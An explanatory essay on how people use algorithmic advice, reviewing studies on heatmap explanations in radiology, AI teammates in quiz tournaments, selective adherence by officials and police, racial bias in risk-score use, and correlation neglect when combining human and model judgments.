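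Software that explains its recommendations gives reasons for them even when they are wrong. People who don't know the subject can only judge whether the reasons sound good. It is reasonable for them to be swayed, because good-sounding reasons are some evidence that an answer is right. But unless wrong answers come with noticeably worse reasons, explanations will lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

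Many medical AI systems show a heatmap with each prediction, colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

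In Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The heatmaps showed that the biased models relied on parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but clinicians benefited only if they noticed this and concluded that the prediction was therefore worthless.

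The best evidence that heatmaps help people reject wrong recommendations comes from an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI ratings, then with ratings and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a shifted rating before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it only after a first reading, they abandoned a correct judgment for it in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

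These are large improvements, but the heatmap session always came last, so practice may account for some of them. The errors the researchers made for the study may also have been easier to spot than real ones. If they changed only the rating and left the model's heatmap as it was, the heatmap would have contradicted the false rating. When a model really is mistaken, its heatmap comes from the same mistake. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the model looked, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

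Defenders of explanations reply that most experiments have tested the wrong kind of explanation. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Their participants solved mazes with a simulated AI adviser. Finding the exit of a hard maze takes a long time, but if the explanation draws the proposed route, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. These explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. Participants also over-relied less when they had more money at stake.

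Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people choose well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This accounts for most of the results above. People can see whether a drawn route crosses a wall, but a radiologist shown a coloured patch on a scan must still decide whether the tissue is cancerous. Verification is hard in many of the jobs where agencies use predictions. For example, no explanation of a child's risk score will let a hotline worker confirm that the child would come to harm.

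### A quiz tournament in which people chose well

People did much better in two quiz tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues ran for *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On the questions relevant here, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer.

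The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random and 81.7% for the teams' final answers. Choosing perfectly between the two AI answers would have produced a right answer only 77.6% of the time. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have made that mistake, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

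The first of these rates looks better than it should because teams seldom received wrong advice without some support for the right answer. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team initially had the right answer, at least one AI teammate agreed with it. In the other 62, neither did, and teams abandoned their right answer 12.9% of the time. Teams also did much worse than the 3.9% rate suggests in the 31 cases where one AI teammate backed their wrong answer and the other had the right one. They stayed wrong in 64.5% of these cases, perhaps because people trust advice that fits what they already believe. All these rates are approximate, since the published case counts add up to more than the 1,440 answers recorded.

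Even so, 12.9% is well below the third of cases in which Pesapane's radiologists gave up a correct reading. The most likely reason is that a trivia answer is easier to recognise than to recall. A player who can't name a composer may see at once that the AI teammate's suggestion fits every clue. Teams that didn't know the answer still picked out the right AI suggestion 83.3% of the time.

The players also usually knew when they were unsure of an answer. They were confident in 632 of their 666 right first answers but only 178 of their 998 wrong ones, though the other 820 include questions they had no answer to. They missed 16.9% of their chances to be corrected when they were confident but wrong, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. The inexperienced brain-scan readers apparently couldn't tell in this way which of their judgments to keep.

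Having two advisers also helped, because a disagreement showed that at least one was wrong. Teams switched to the AI answer 82% of the time when both AI teammates gave the same right answer, and 45% when they disagreed and one was right. Errors were common enough to prevent complacency, and players saw their AI teammates fail in public. When one AI player buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence and the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

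Explanations played a smaller part. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. Players favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, but these features did little to predict correctness. Signs that the system had understood the question predicted correctness much better, but players mostly overlooked them. Only the citing of specific clues from the question ranked highly as a predictor of both correctness and players' choices, and players can check such clues in seconds.

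The tournament can't show which of these conditions mattered most, since the researchers didn't vary them separately. They also used questions written to exploit the different weaknesses of people and machines, so the teams had more to gain than usual from combining the two. A hotline worker sees one score instead of two answers, and the score doesn't help her recognise the truth the way hearing a composer's name helps a team.

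## Following advice that fits existing beliefs

The quiz teams that kept a wrong answer when one AI teammate backed it may have shown *selective adherence*, which means following advice more often when it matches a prior belief or a stereotype.

The teams may also have reasoned that two votes outweigh one, which is often sensible. That makes selective adherence hard to tell apart from good reasoning.

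Following advice that fits existing beliefs can be distinguished from automation bias and algorithm aversion because it depends on what the model recommends. Suppose a benefits official believes that self-employed people often cheat. She accepts nearly every fraud warning about the self-employed and overrides most warnings about everyone else. A researcher might diagnose automation bias from her decisions about the self-employed alone, or algorithm aversion from her other decisions alone. Her override rate across all warnings could look moderate.

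The tendency can be written as a difference between two rates:

selective adherence = P(follow | advice fits belief) − P(follow | advice conflicts with belief)

A positive difference is a sign of bias only if both sorts of advice are equally likely to be right.

### When it is reasonable to doubt surprising advice

Suppose a model warns a food inspector about dirty kitchens. It flags 80% of dirty kitchens and 20% of clean ones, whatever the kind of kitchen. Half of all takeaways are dirty, but only 5% of hospital kitchens are. Among 1,000 takeaways, the model flags 400 dirty ones and 100 clean ones, so 80% of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 hospital kitchens, it flags 40 dirty ones and 190 clean ones, so only 17% are right. An inspector who acts on the warnings about takeaways but doubts the ones about hospitals is reasoning well.

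Now suppose the developers train the model on how clean each kind of kitchen usually is, and it issues a warning only when a kitchen is probably dirty. It will rarely flag a hospital, and only when the evidence is unusually strong. An inspector who still dismisses these warnings because hospitals are usually clean is counting that fact twice, since the model already accounts for it.

She behaves the same way in both cases, so her override record can't show whether she is biased. To find out, the agency would have to inspect a random sample of flagged kitchens, including ones she would have skipped. If the flagged hospital kitchens are dirty as often as the flagged takeaways, her extra doubt about the hospital flags is unfounded.

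Experimenters can also keep the advice and evidence the same and change only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the ethnicity suggested by a person's name. If people follow the advice more often with one name than another, the name must have affected them. This doesn't show whether they made more mistakes, but fairness may forbid an official to judge someone by ethnicity even when the generalisation behind the judgement is accurate.

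### Three experiments on dismissing teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) took the second approach in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Their participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so laypeople do face such decisions. The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

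For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. Dismissing that teacher counted as following the score.

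In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Across both experiments, they were 11.1% and 10.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pooled test would probably have detected a gap of about five points but could easily have missed a smaller one.

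About four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Another 8% or so dismissed the teacher who had neither the worst evaluation nor the worst score, and they may have been careless. If careless participants were equally likely to dismiss the teacher with the worst score, a 4, then only about 3% of participants actually gave the score more weight than the evaluation.

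The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, followed most false directives. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people defer to automation mainly where they are used to it working well. The students had at least watched their aid get most events right, whereas the participants playing board members made only one decision. The board members may also have been wrong to be sceptical. Anyone who believed the 95% claim had a good reason to follow the score, so their overrides could equally be under-reliance.

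The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed the answers of the 792 participants of Dutch descent. In February 2021, they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent. The table shows how often participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

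| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Public | Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants | Both combined | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among the public, the combined gap of 3.7 points comes from comparing about 47 people out of 383 with 35 out of 409. It was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = .04), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used because they had predicted the direction in advance. A two-sided test gives p = .08. When they excluded participants who hadn't read the task properly, the rates were 9.5% and 7%, a smaller gap that was no longer significant.

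Almost all of the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the scores. For the algorithm's scores, the gap was one point, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 5 points in the opposite direction to 7 points in the predicted one. The experiment therefore gives almost no direct evidence that people are selective with algorithms. It also doesn't show that they are less selective with algorithms than with experts, because the difference between the two gaps may be chance (p = .15).

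A more basic problem is that every participant saw scores, and only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had a Moroccan name. Some participants might have been readier to dismiss El Amrani even without scores, which would be ordinary discrimination unrelated to the advice. A group that saw no scores would have helped to separate such discrimination from the effect of the advice.

### After the childcare benefits scandal

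The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name (p = .02, two-sided). They also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts, by 4.8% to 8.6%.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk applications, with nationality as one of its inputs. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand. They wrongly accused many families, most with dual nationality, of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the experiment.

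The scandal may well have made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. But all of them took part after the scandal broke, so there is no earlier group to compare them with. They may instead have wanted to look fair, especially since a government-owned organisation ran the survey. They might also differ from the public in training or background, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that this explains the result, because other studies have found discrimination among officials too.

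The 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the experts (6.9% compared with 8.8%). This supports the idea that the scandal had reduced trust in algorithms, but it doesn't explain why the ethnic pattern reversed.

The three experiments are therefore weak evidence that people follow advice more readily when it fits an ethnic stereotype, and weaker still when the advice comes from an algorithm. They are better evidence that people don't automatically prefer an algorithm's advice to a human expert's, at least when they have no experience of the algorithm. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a repeat of the experiment that makes some participants accountable for their decisions, but it reports no results.

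### Police officers and unexpected advice

Advice can also conflict with someone's professional judgment. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three imaginary cases each: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects had fled, and each officer chose which of two places to go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

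Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed officers to find out which place their colleagues would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they would expect the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the expected place in some cases and the unexpected one in others.

Officers then rated how much they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for expected advice and 4.9 for unexpected advice, with an estimated difference of 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Even the unexpected advice scored well above the midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

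Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, but the link was weak. Based on the published regression, the difference in trust would raise the share of recommendations followed from about 57% to 59%. The full effect of expected advice may be much larger, since an officer who was already going to the motorway follows the advice whether or not she trusts it. Selten and colleagues don't report how often officers followed each kind of advice. Their analysis also leaves out a group of officers who chose without advice, which would have shown where officers go when they decide for themselves.

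Some recommendations came with a one-sentence explanation. In the robbery scenario, the explanation for the unexpected place was that going there would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town. Trust was 0.13 points higher with an explanation, a difference not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). This rules out a large effect on trust but not a modest one. The effect also did not detectably differ between expected and unexpected advice.

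Selten and colleagues conclude from this that even well-explained AI advice won't overturn an officer's intuition. Their study is a weak test of that claim, because officers got only a one-sentence explanation of why the place might be useful and still couldn't check which way the suspects had gone.

The suspects were imaginary, so neither place was the right answer. The officers' doubts about unexpected advice may also have reflected valuable experience. The teacher experiments have the same limitation, because nobody knows which teacher would have performed worst. These studies can show that people's beliefs affect whether they follow advice, but not that their decisions became less accurate.

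### Race and risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, could compare people's answers with what happened because they used the records of American defendants whom courts had released before trial. They built a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether each defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court.

In their experiment, 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the same risk. The profiles mentioned race. One group also saw the model's score, and another judged the same defendants without it. Participants could earn up to $2 extra for accurate estimates.

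With the two groups, Green and Chen could measure how far a score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

For example, suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%. The score moved the estimate halfway from 30% to 50%, so its influence is 0.5. This measure accounts for how risky people thought each defendant was without the score, which the teacher experiments couldn't do.

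When a score suggested a higher risk than participants would otherwise have estimated, it influenced their estimates 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to set their estimate above the score when the defendant was black.

Green and Chen checked the model for fairness and found it well calibrated. If it was also well calibrated within each racial group, a score of 40% meant the same risk for a black defendant as for a white one, so participants had no reason to treat the two differently, even though the model didn't consider race. Participants who saw the score were also less accurate than the score itself, although this doesn't show how much of their error came from treating defendants differently by race.

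The participants weren't judges, and they only predicted risk. A judge deciding whether to release someone also has to consider the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, also worry that risk scores make people focus more on reducing risk and less on other goals.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment, which added a task about loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the model's score. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate. But under every one, people failed to adjust their reliance to the model's accuracy and still responded to its scores in a biased way.

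Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report Megan Stevenson's finding that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, the judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants than for black ones. Green and Chen's two papers cite one analysis of Kentucky's scores that found no effect on racial disparities and another that found an increase. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found in a randomised trial that giving child protection workers an algorithm reduced the surveillance of Black children, and that the workers didn't follow its predictions mechanically.

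### Agreement as a sign of quality

People may also use their beliefs to judge the model as a whole. If nobody tells them how often it is right, they can still judge it by how often it agrees with them. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin have studied this behavior.

The proxy works well under some conditions. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on yes-or-no questions, the model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

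P(agree) = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

Someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate model in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 56%. She could probably tell which model she had after about 50 cases. But someone who is right only 55% of the time agrees with the better model in 54% of cases and with the worse one in 51%. She would need about 2,000 cases to tell, so the people who most need a good model are the least able to recognise one by how often it agrees with them.

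If the model's errors aren't independent of the person's, agreement can be misleading. A perfect model would agree with the 80% accurate person only 80% of the time, while a model that repeated all her mistakes would agree with her every time, and she would conclude that it was the better model.

A person's agreement with a single recommendation is also evidence that it is right. If the person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model will be right 90% of the time when they agree and only 63% of the time when they disagree. The person should therefore be less confident in the model when it contradicts them, but should still follow it. If they always keep their own answer, they will be right 70% of the time, the same as without the model.

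People sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants picked the adviser they would rather ask. The most popular adviser, with 40%, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision. The adviser that matched both the values and the decision got about 32%.

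The researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values, so the "opposite" decision may sometimes have been the one the participant wanted. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences also shifted towards the adviser who agreed on both counts. The study still suggests that people may welcome disagreement from an adviser who seems to share their values, although choosing an adviser is different from following the advice.

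### Errors that people and models share

Overriding is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Selective adherence makes people worst at catching the mistakes they would have made themselves.

Suppose the benefits official receives 200 recommendations. She overrides 10% of the 100 that fit her beliefs and 50% of the 100 that conflict with them. She cannot otherwise tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The model makes 40 errors, and the table shows how much the results depend on how those errors are split between the two groups.

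| The model's 40 errors | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Error discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fit her beliefs, 30 conflict | 16 of 40 (40%) | 44 of 160 (27.5%) | +12.5 points |
| 30 fit her beliefs, 10 conflict | 8 of 40 (20%) | 52 of 160 (32.5%) | −12.5 points |

She follows the same habit in both rows. If most of the model's errors conflict with her beliefs, the habit helps her find them, but she still lowers accuracy because 44 of her 60 overrides are detrimental. If most of the errors fit her beliefs, she does worse than someone who overrides at random.

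The second situation is likely when a model has learned from the decisions of people like her. If officials have long suspected the self-employed, they will have investigated them more often and found more fraud among them, even if other people commit fraud just as often. A model trained on the records of these investigations may then overestimate the risk for self-employed people, and an official with the same suspicion will see nothing odd in its warnings.

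Something similar happened in the childcare benefits scandal. According to a newspaper report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The officials were supposed to check the algorithm, but they shared its bias and failed to correct it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal illustrates selective adherence, but they don't give the figures needed to establish that, which would show whether officials overrode the algorithm less often for families of foreign descent than for others.

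Correcting the model may not be enough either. If the developers remove its bias against the self-employed, it will clear more of them, and the official will override many of those recommendations because they conflict with her beliefs. Selten and colleagues have the same concern about police officers, whose distrust of unexpected advice may lead them to correct a faulty system but also to resist a fair one.

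Supervisors also have trouble finding errors that the official and the model share. An agency that reviews only overrides will miss these errors, because they occur in cases where the two agreed. It would have to check a random sample of those cases too. The official may also become more confident in her mistakes, because she treats the score as a second opinion even though it comes from the same records as her own belief.

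## Counting the same evidence twice

When the benefits official counts the model's score as a second opinion, she treats it as independent of her own judgment, even though the two share evidence. This error is called *correlation neglect*, and even a fair-minded person can make it just by adding up the two opinions.

### How to combine two opinions

*Odds* compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 50% means even odds. A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. If a shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it, its likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by 4. A finding that is six times as common in patients without the disease divides the odds by 6.

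With two pieces of evidence, one multiplies twice:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

This is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. Among patients who all have the disease, knowing one piece must not help to predict the other, and the same must hold among healthy patients. The rule still works when two doctors agree because their patients really are ill, but it fails if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes about the same patients.

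*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independent evidence can add. In it, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

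But suppose the doctor and the model both rely on the same spot on the same scan and always flag the same people. The second flag then adds nothing, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who multiplies anyway will believe that a patient is probably ill when about 14 in 15 such patients are healthy. In general, the correct multiplier is the second opinion's likelihood ratio once the first opinion is known. For a duplicate flag, that ratio is 1.

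People can also count the starting odds twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a doctor and a model each find independent evidence that triples the odds. Each puts the probability at 25%. Their evidence together multiplies the odds by nine, so the right answer is 50%. Averaging the two opinions still gives 25%. Multiplying the two sets of odds gives only 10%, because each 25% already allows for the disease being rare, and multiplying them counts that rarity twice.

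### Two separate errors

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people depart from the correct rule with an equation adapted from the economist David Grether. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × log(odds on own information)

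Here b is the weight a person gives the model and d is the weight she gives her own information, which includes how common the disease is. An ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1 and uses the prediction's likelihood ratio conditional on what she already knows.

*Automation neglect* means giving the model's information too little weight relative to one's own, so that b is smaller than d. Agarwal and colleagues call the reverse, where b is larger than d, automation bias, although a person can give a prediction too much weight even after searching diligently for contrary evidence.

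Correlation neglect is a mistake about the likelihood ratio and does not involve b or d. The person uses the ratio that the prediction would have for someone who knew nothing else about the case. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, because their definition covers any kind of dependence between the two sources. A person can make either error alone or both, and their estimates suggest that radiologists make both.

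Suppose a doctor starts from even odds that a patient has a disease. The X-ray favours disease 4 to 1. The patient's history, which only the doctor knows, counts 6 to 1 against it. The model's only input is the X-ray, which it weighs exactly as the doctor does, so its output is also 4 to 1 in favour of disease. The right odds of disease are 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, and the model's output shouldn't change them. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the doctor should conclude that the patient doesn't have the disease.

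The table shows what happens if she treats the report as new evidence and gives it various weights.

| Weight on the model (b) | Odds of disease | Probability | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 | 40% | No disease |
| 0.25 | 5.7 to 6 | 49% | No disease |
| 0.5 | 8 to 6 | 57% | Disease |
| 1 | 16 to 6 | 73% | Disease |

If she gives the model full weight, she counts the X-ray twice, reaches 73% and decides wrongly. Halving the weight doesn't correct the decision, but any weight below about 0.29 does. A weight that brings her to 49% still leaves her probability too high, but she decides correctly. Automation neglect can therefore limit the damage from correlation neglect. If a training course persuaded this doctor to take the model more seriously but didn't stop her double-counting, she would make worse decisions.

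Double-counting often leaves the decision unchanged. If the history had favoured disease 6 to 1, she would have put the probability of disease at 99% instead of 96%, which is overconfident but leads to the same conclusion. Double-counting matters most when her private information contradicts the shared evidence and only narrowly outweighs it.

### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

Now suppose the doctor's evidence favours disease 2 to 1, and the model includes new, independent evidence that counts 3 to 1 against it. The right probability of disease is 40%. If the doctor gives the model a weight of 0.5, she ends up at 54% and wrongly concludes that the patient has the disease, as she would have without the model. With a weight of 0.75, she ends up at 47% and decides correctly.

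Someone who gives the model too little weight moves from her own opinion towards the one an ideal reasoner would reach, but stops partway. If she moves far enough to change her decision, the ideal reasoner would have changed it too, because he would have moved further in the same direction. Some of these changes will still turn out badly by chance, and the argument assumes that she still gives her own information its full weight. Giving the model too much weight can be harmful, because she may move past the ideal reasoner's opinion and change a decision she should have kept.

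Correlation neglect can have the same effect, as in the X-ray example. It can also move a person in the wrong direction. Suppose a doctor and a model are equally capable and share half of their evidence. The doctor's evidence favours disease 9 to 1, and the model's favours it 2 to 1. A doctor who multiplies these odds gets 18 to 1 and becomes more confident when they should become less confident.

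She should have become less confident. If all her evidence together comes to 9 to 1, the half that she shares with the model probably contributes about 3 to 1. The model reached only 2 to 1, so the half that only the model has probably points against disease. A formula in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the right odds at about 7 to 1. If she gave the model less weight, her mistake would be smaller, but her confidence would still move in the wrong direction.

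### Double-counting in the laboratory

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people double-count evidence even when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality, so the best answer was the average of the four.

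One group saw the four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three. In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average about 9.9. Averaging these four numbers gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of the correct 25%. To undo the overlap, participants had to double each average they were shown and subtract A's estimate. They had all passed a quiz that required them to calculate these averages, so they knew how the overlap arose.

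In nine of ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double-counting. The second group earned about €2.70 less per person, nearly half the average performance pay. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes, participants spent longer on the tasks but double-counted just as much.

Participants would have had trouble discovering the mistake from their results. Double-counting makes answers too high when A's estimate is higher than the others and too low when it is lower, so the errors cancel out over time. Sometimes double-counting helps by luck. In the task above, the true number was 10, so participants who double-counted came closer than those who reasoned correctly.

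Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it almost completely. The second group's median was 0.68 on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (full neglect), according to Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix. The median was only 0.24 in another group of 46, who did the same tasks but could start whenever they had finished reading the instructions. The size of the effect therefore seems to vary a good deal.

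Most people could correct for the overlap once they noticed that it mattered, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. With only two computers and one mixed number, the median fell to zero. With two computers and three mixed numbers, the calculation was no harder, yet the median rose to 0.25. When participants did both the overlapping and the non-overlapping version of the original task, which drew their attention to the difference, the great majority answered correctly.

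A doctor using one model has two sources, which resembles the version of the experiment where neglect disappeared. But those participants knew exactly which number they were seeing twice. A doctor who sees a probability of 80% usually can't tell how much of it comes from features she has already considered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many intelligent people double-count even when paid to be accurate, but weak evidence of how much doctors do.

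### Weak, middling and strong models

Amin et al. and Kong et al. calculate how double-counting affects people on average over many cases. The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

In both papers, a person and a model each have some clues about the truth, drawn from the same pool, and each clue has its own random error. The *overlap* is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. In Amin and colleagues' paper, the person estimates a number and wants to minimise the squared error. In Kong and colleagues' paper, the person answers a yes-or-no question, starting from even odds, and wants to be right as often as possible. In either case, an ideal reasoner never does worse by seeing the model's advice.

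In Amin and colleagues' version, the expected squared error of someone who ignores the overlap is:

expected error = 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

P, H and A are the precision of the person's starting knowledge, her own clues and the model's clues, and λ is the overlap between the two sets of clues. The first term is the error she would make if the two sets were separate, and the second is the error that the overlap adds. The table gives the expected error when two-thirds of the model's clues overlap with hers and P and H are both 1.

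| Model's precision | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The weak model makes her slightly worse, because it adds few new clues and she counts the old ones again. With the middling model, she does better than either could alone. The strong model also helps her, but it would do better without her because she gives too much weight to the clues they share. With these numbers, a model starts to help her at a precision of 0.67 and does better alone above 1.11.

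If less than half of the model's clues overlap with hers, even a weak model helps. If the overlap is above 75%, she never does better with the model than the better of the two would do alone. The 75% cut-off approaches 100% as her starting knowledge becomes vaguer.

In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with a model stronger than they were did worse than the model alone, which fits the theory's prediction about strong models. People who were better than the model did gain from using it. That also fits the theory if their evidence overlapped little with the model's, or if the model was nearly as good as they were.

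The predicted harm from weak models is also small. The formula implies that ignoring the overlap never raises the expected squared error more than an eighth above the person's error alone. For yes-or-no questions, Kong and colleagues' equations imply that a person who gives the model its full weight never loses more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The much larger drop that Jabbour and colleagues found with deliberately biased models must have another cause, because both theories assume that the model reports the strength of its evidence correctly.

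### More trust is not always better

Kong and colleagues describe a person with two numbers. *Awareness* is the share of the overlap that she allows for, from 0 for complete neglect to 1 for full correction. *Trust* multiplies the weight that her beliefs about the overlap would justify giving the model, so a trust of 0.5 halves that weight. Kong and colleagues link low awareness to what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, and trust that is too high or too low to what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss.

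Suppose a person already has 90% of the model's clues and ignores the overlap. With full trust, she benefits only from models at least 80% as capable as she is. With a trust of 0.5, she benefits from models at least 60% as capable, because she gives the repeated evidence less weight. A model 70% as capable therefore helps her at a trust of 0.5 but harms her at full trust.

The best level of trust depends on the model, and low trust makes the assisted person perform worse when the model is strong. At 50% overlap, if her trust is 0.5, the model alone overtakes her once it is 1.41 times as capable as she is. If she trusts it fully, it overtakes her at 1.62 times.

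The benefit of distrust is tiny, though. In the example with 90% overlap, a person who is right 76.0% of the time without the model would reach 76.1% with half trust and drop to 75.8% with full trust. A manager would be unwise to encourage distrust for such a small difference, especially since distrust loses more accuracy once the model improves.

### Which results depend on the form of the evidence

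Agarwal and colleagues allow the two sources to take any form, so their conclusions that automation neglect alone is harmless and that correlation neglect can be harmful don't depend on the sources following bell curves. Amin and colleagues also have a general result, that the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information minus the loss from misusing it. This result holds for squared error and some related measures, but not for a simple count of right and wrong answers.

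The exact cut-offs between weak, middling and strong models depend on Kong and colleagues' assumption that the log-likelihood ratios of the person and the model follow a joint normal distribution. This is a fair approximation when the person and the model each add up many small clues, but a poor one when a single fact settles the case, as when a hotline caller has confused a family with their neighbours.

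Double-counting makes people overconfident, but whether that changes a yes-or-no decision also depends on the starting odds. With even odds, the decision depends only on which side the evidence favours. If the person and the model are also equally capable, an ideal reasoner would reduce the weight on both equally, so someone who reduces neither will make the same decisions. With uneven odds, overconfidence can change decisions, because the person moves too far from the starting odds.

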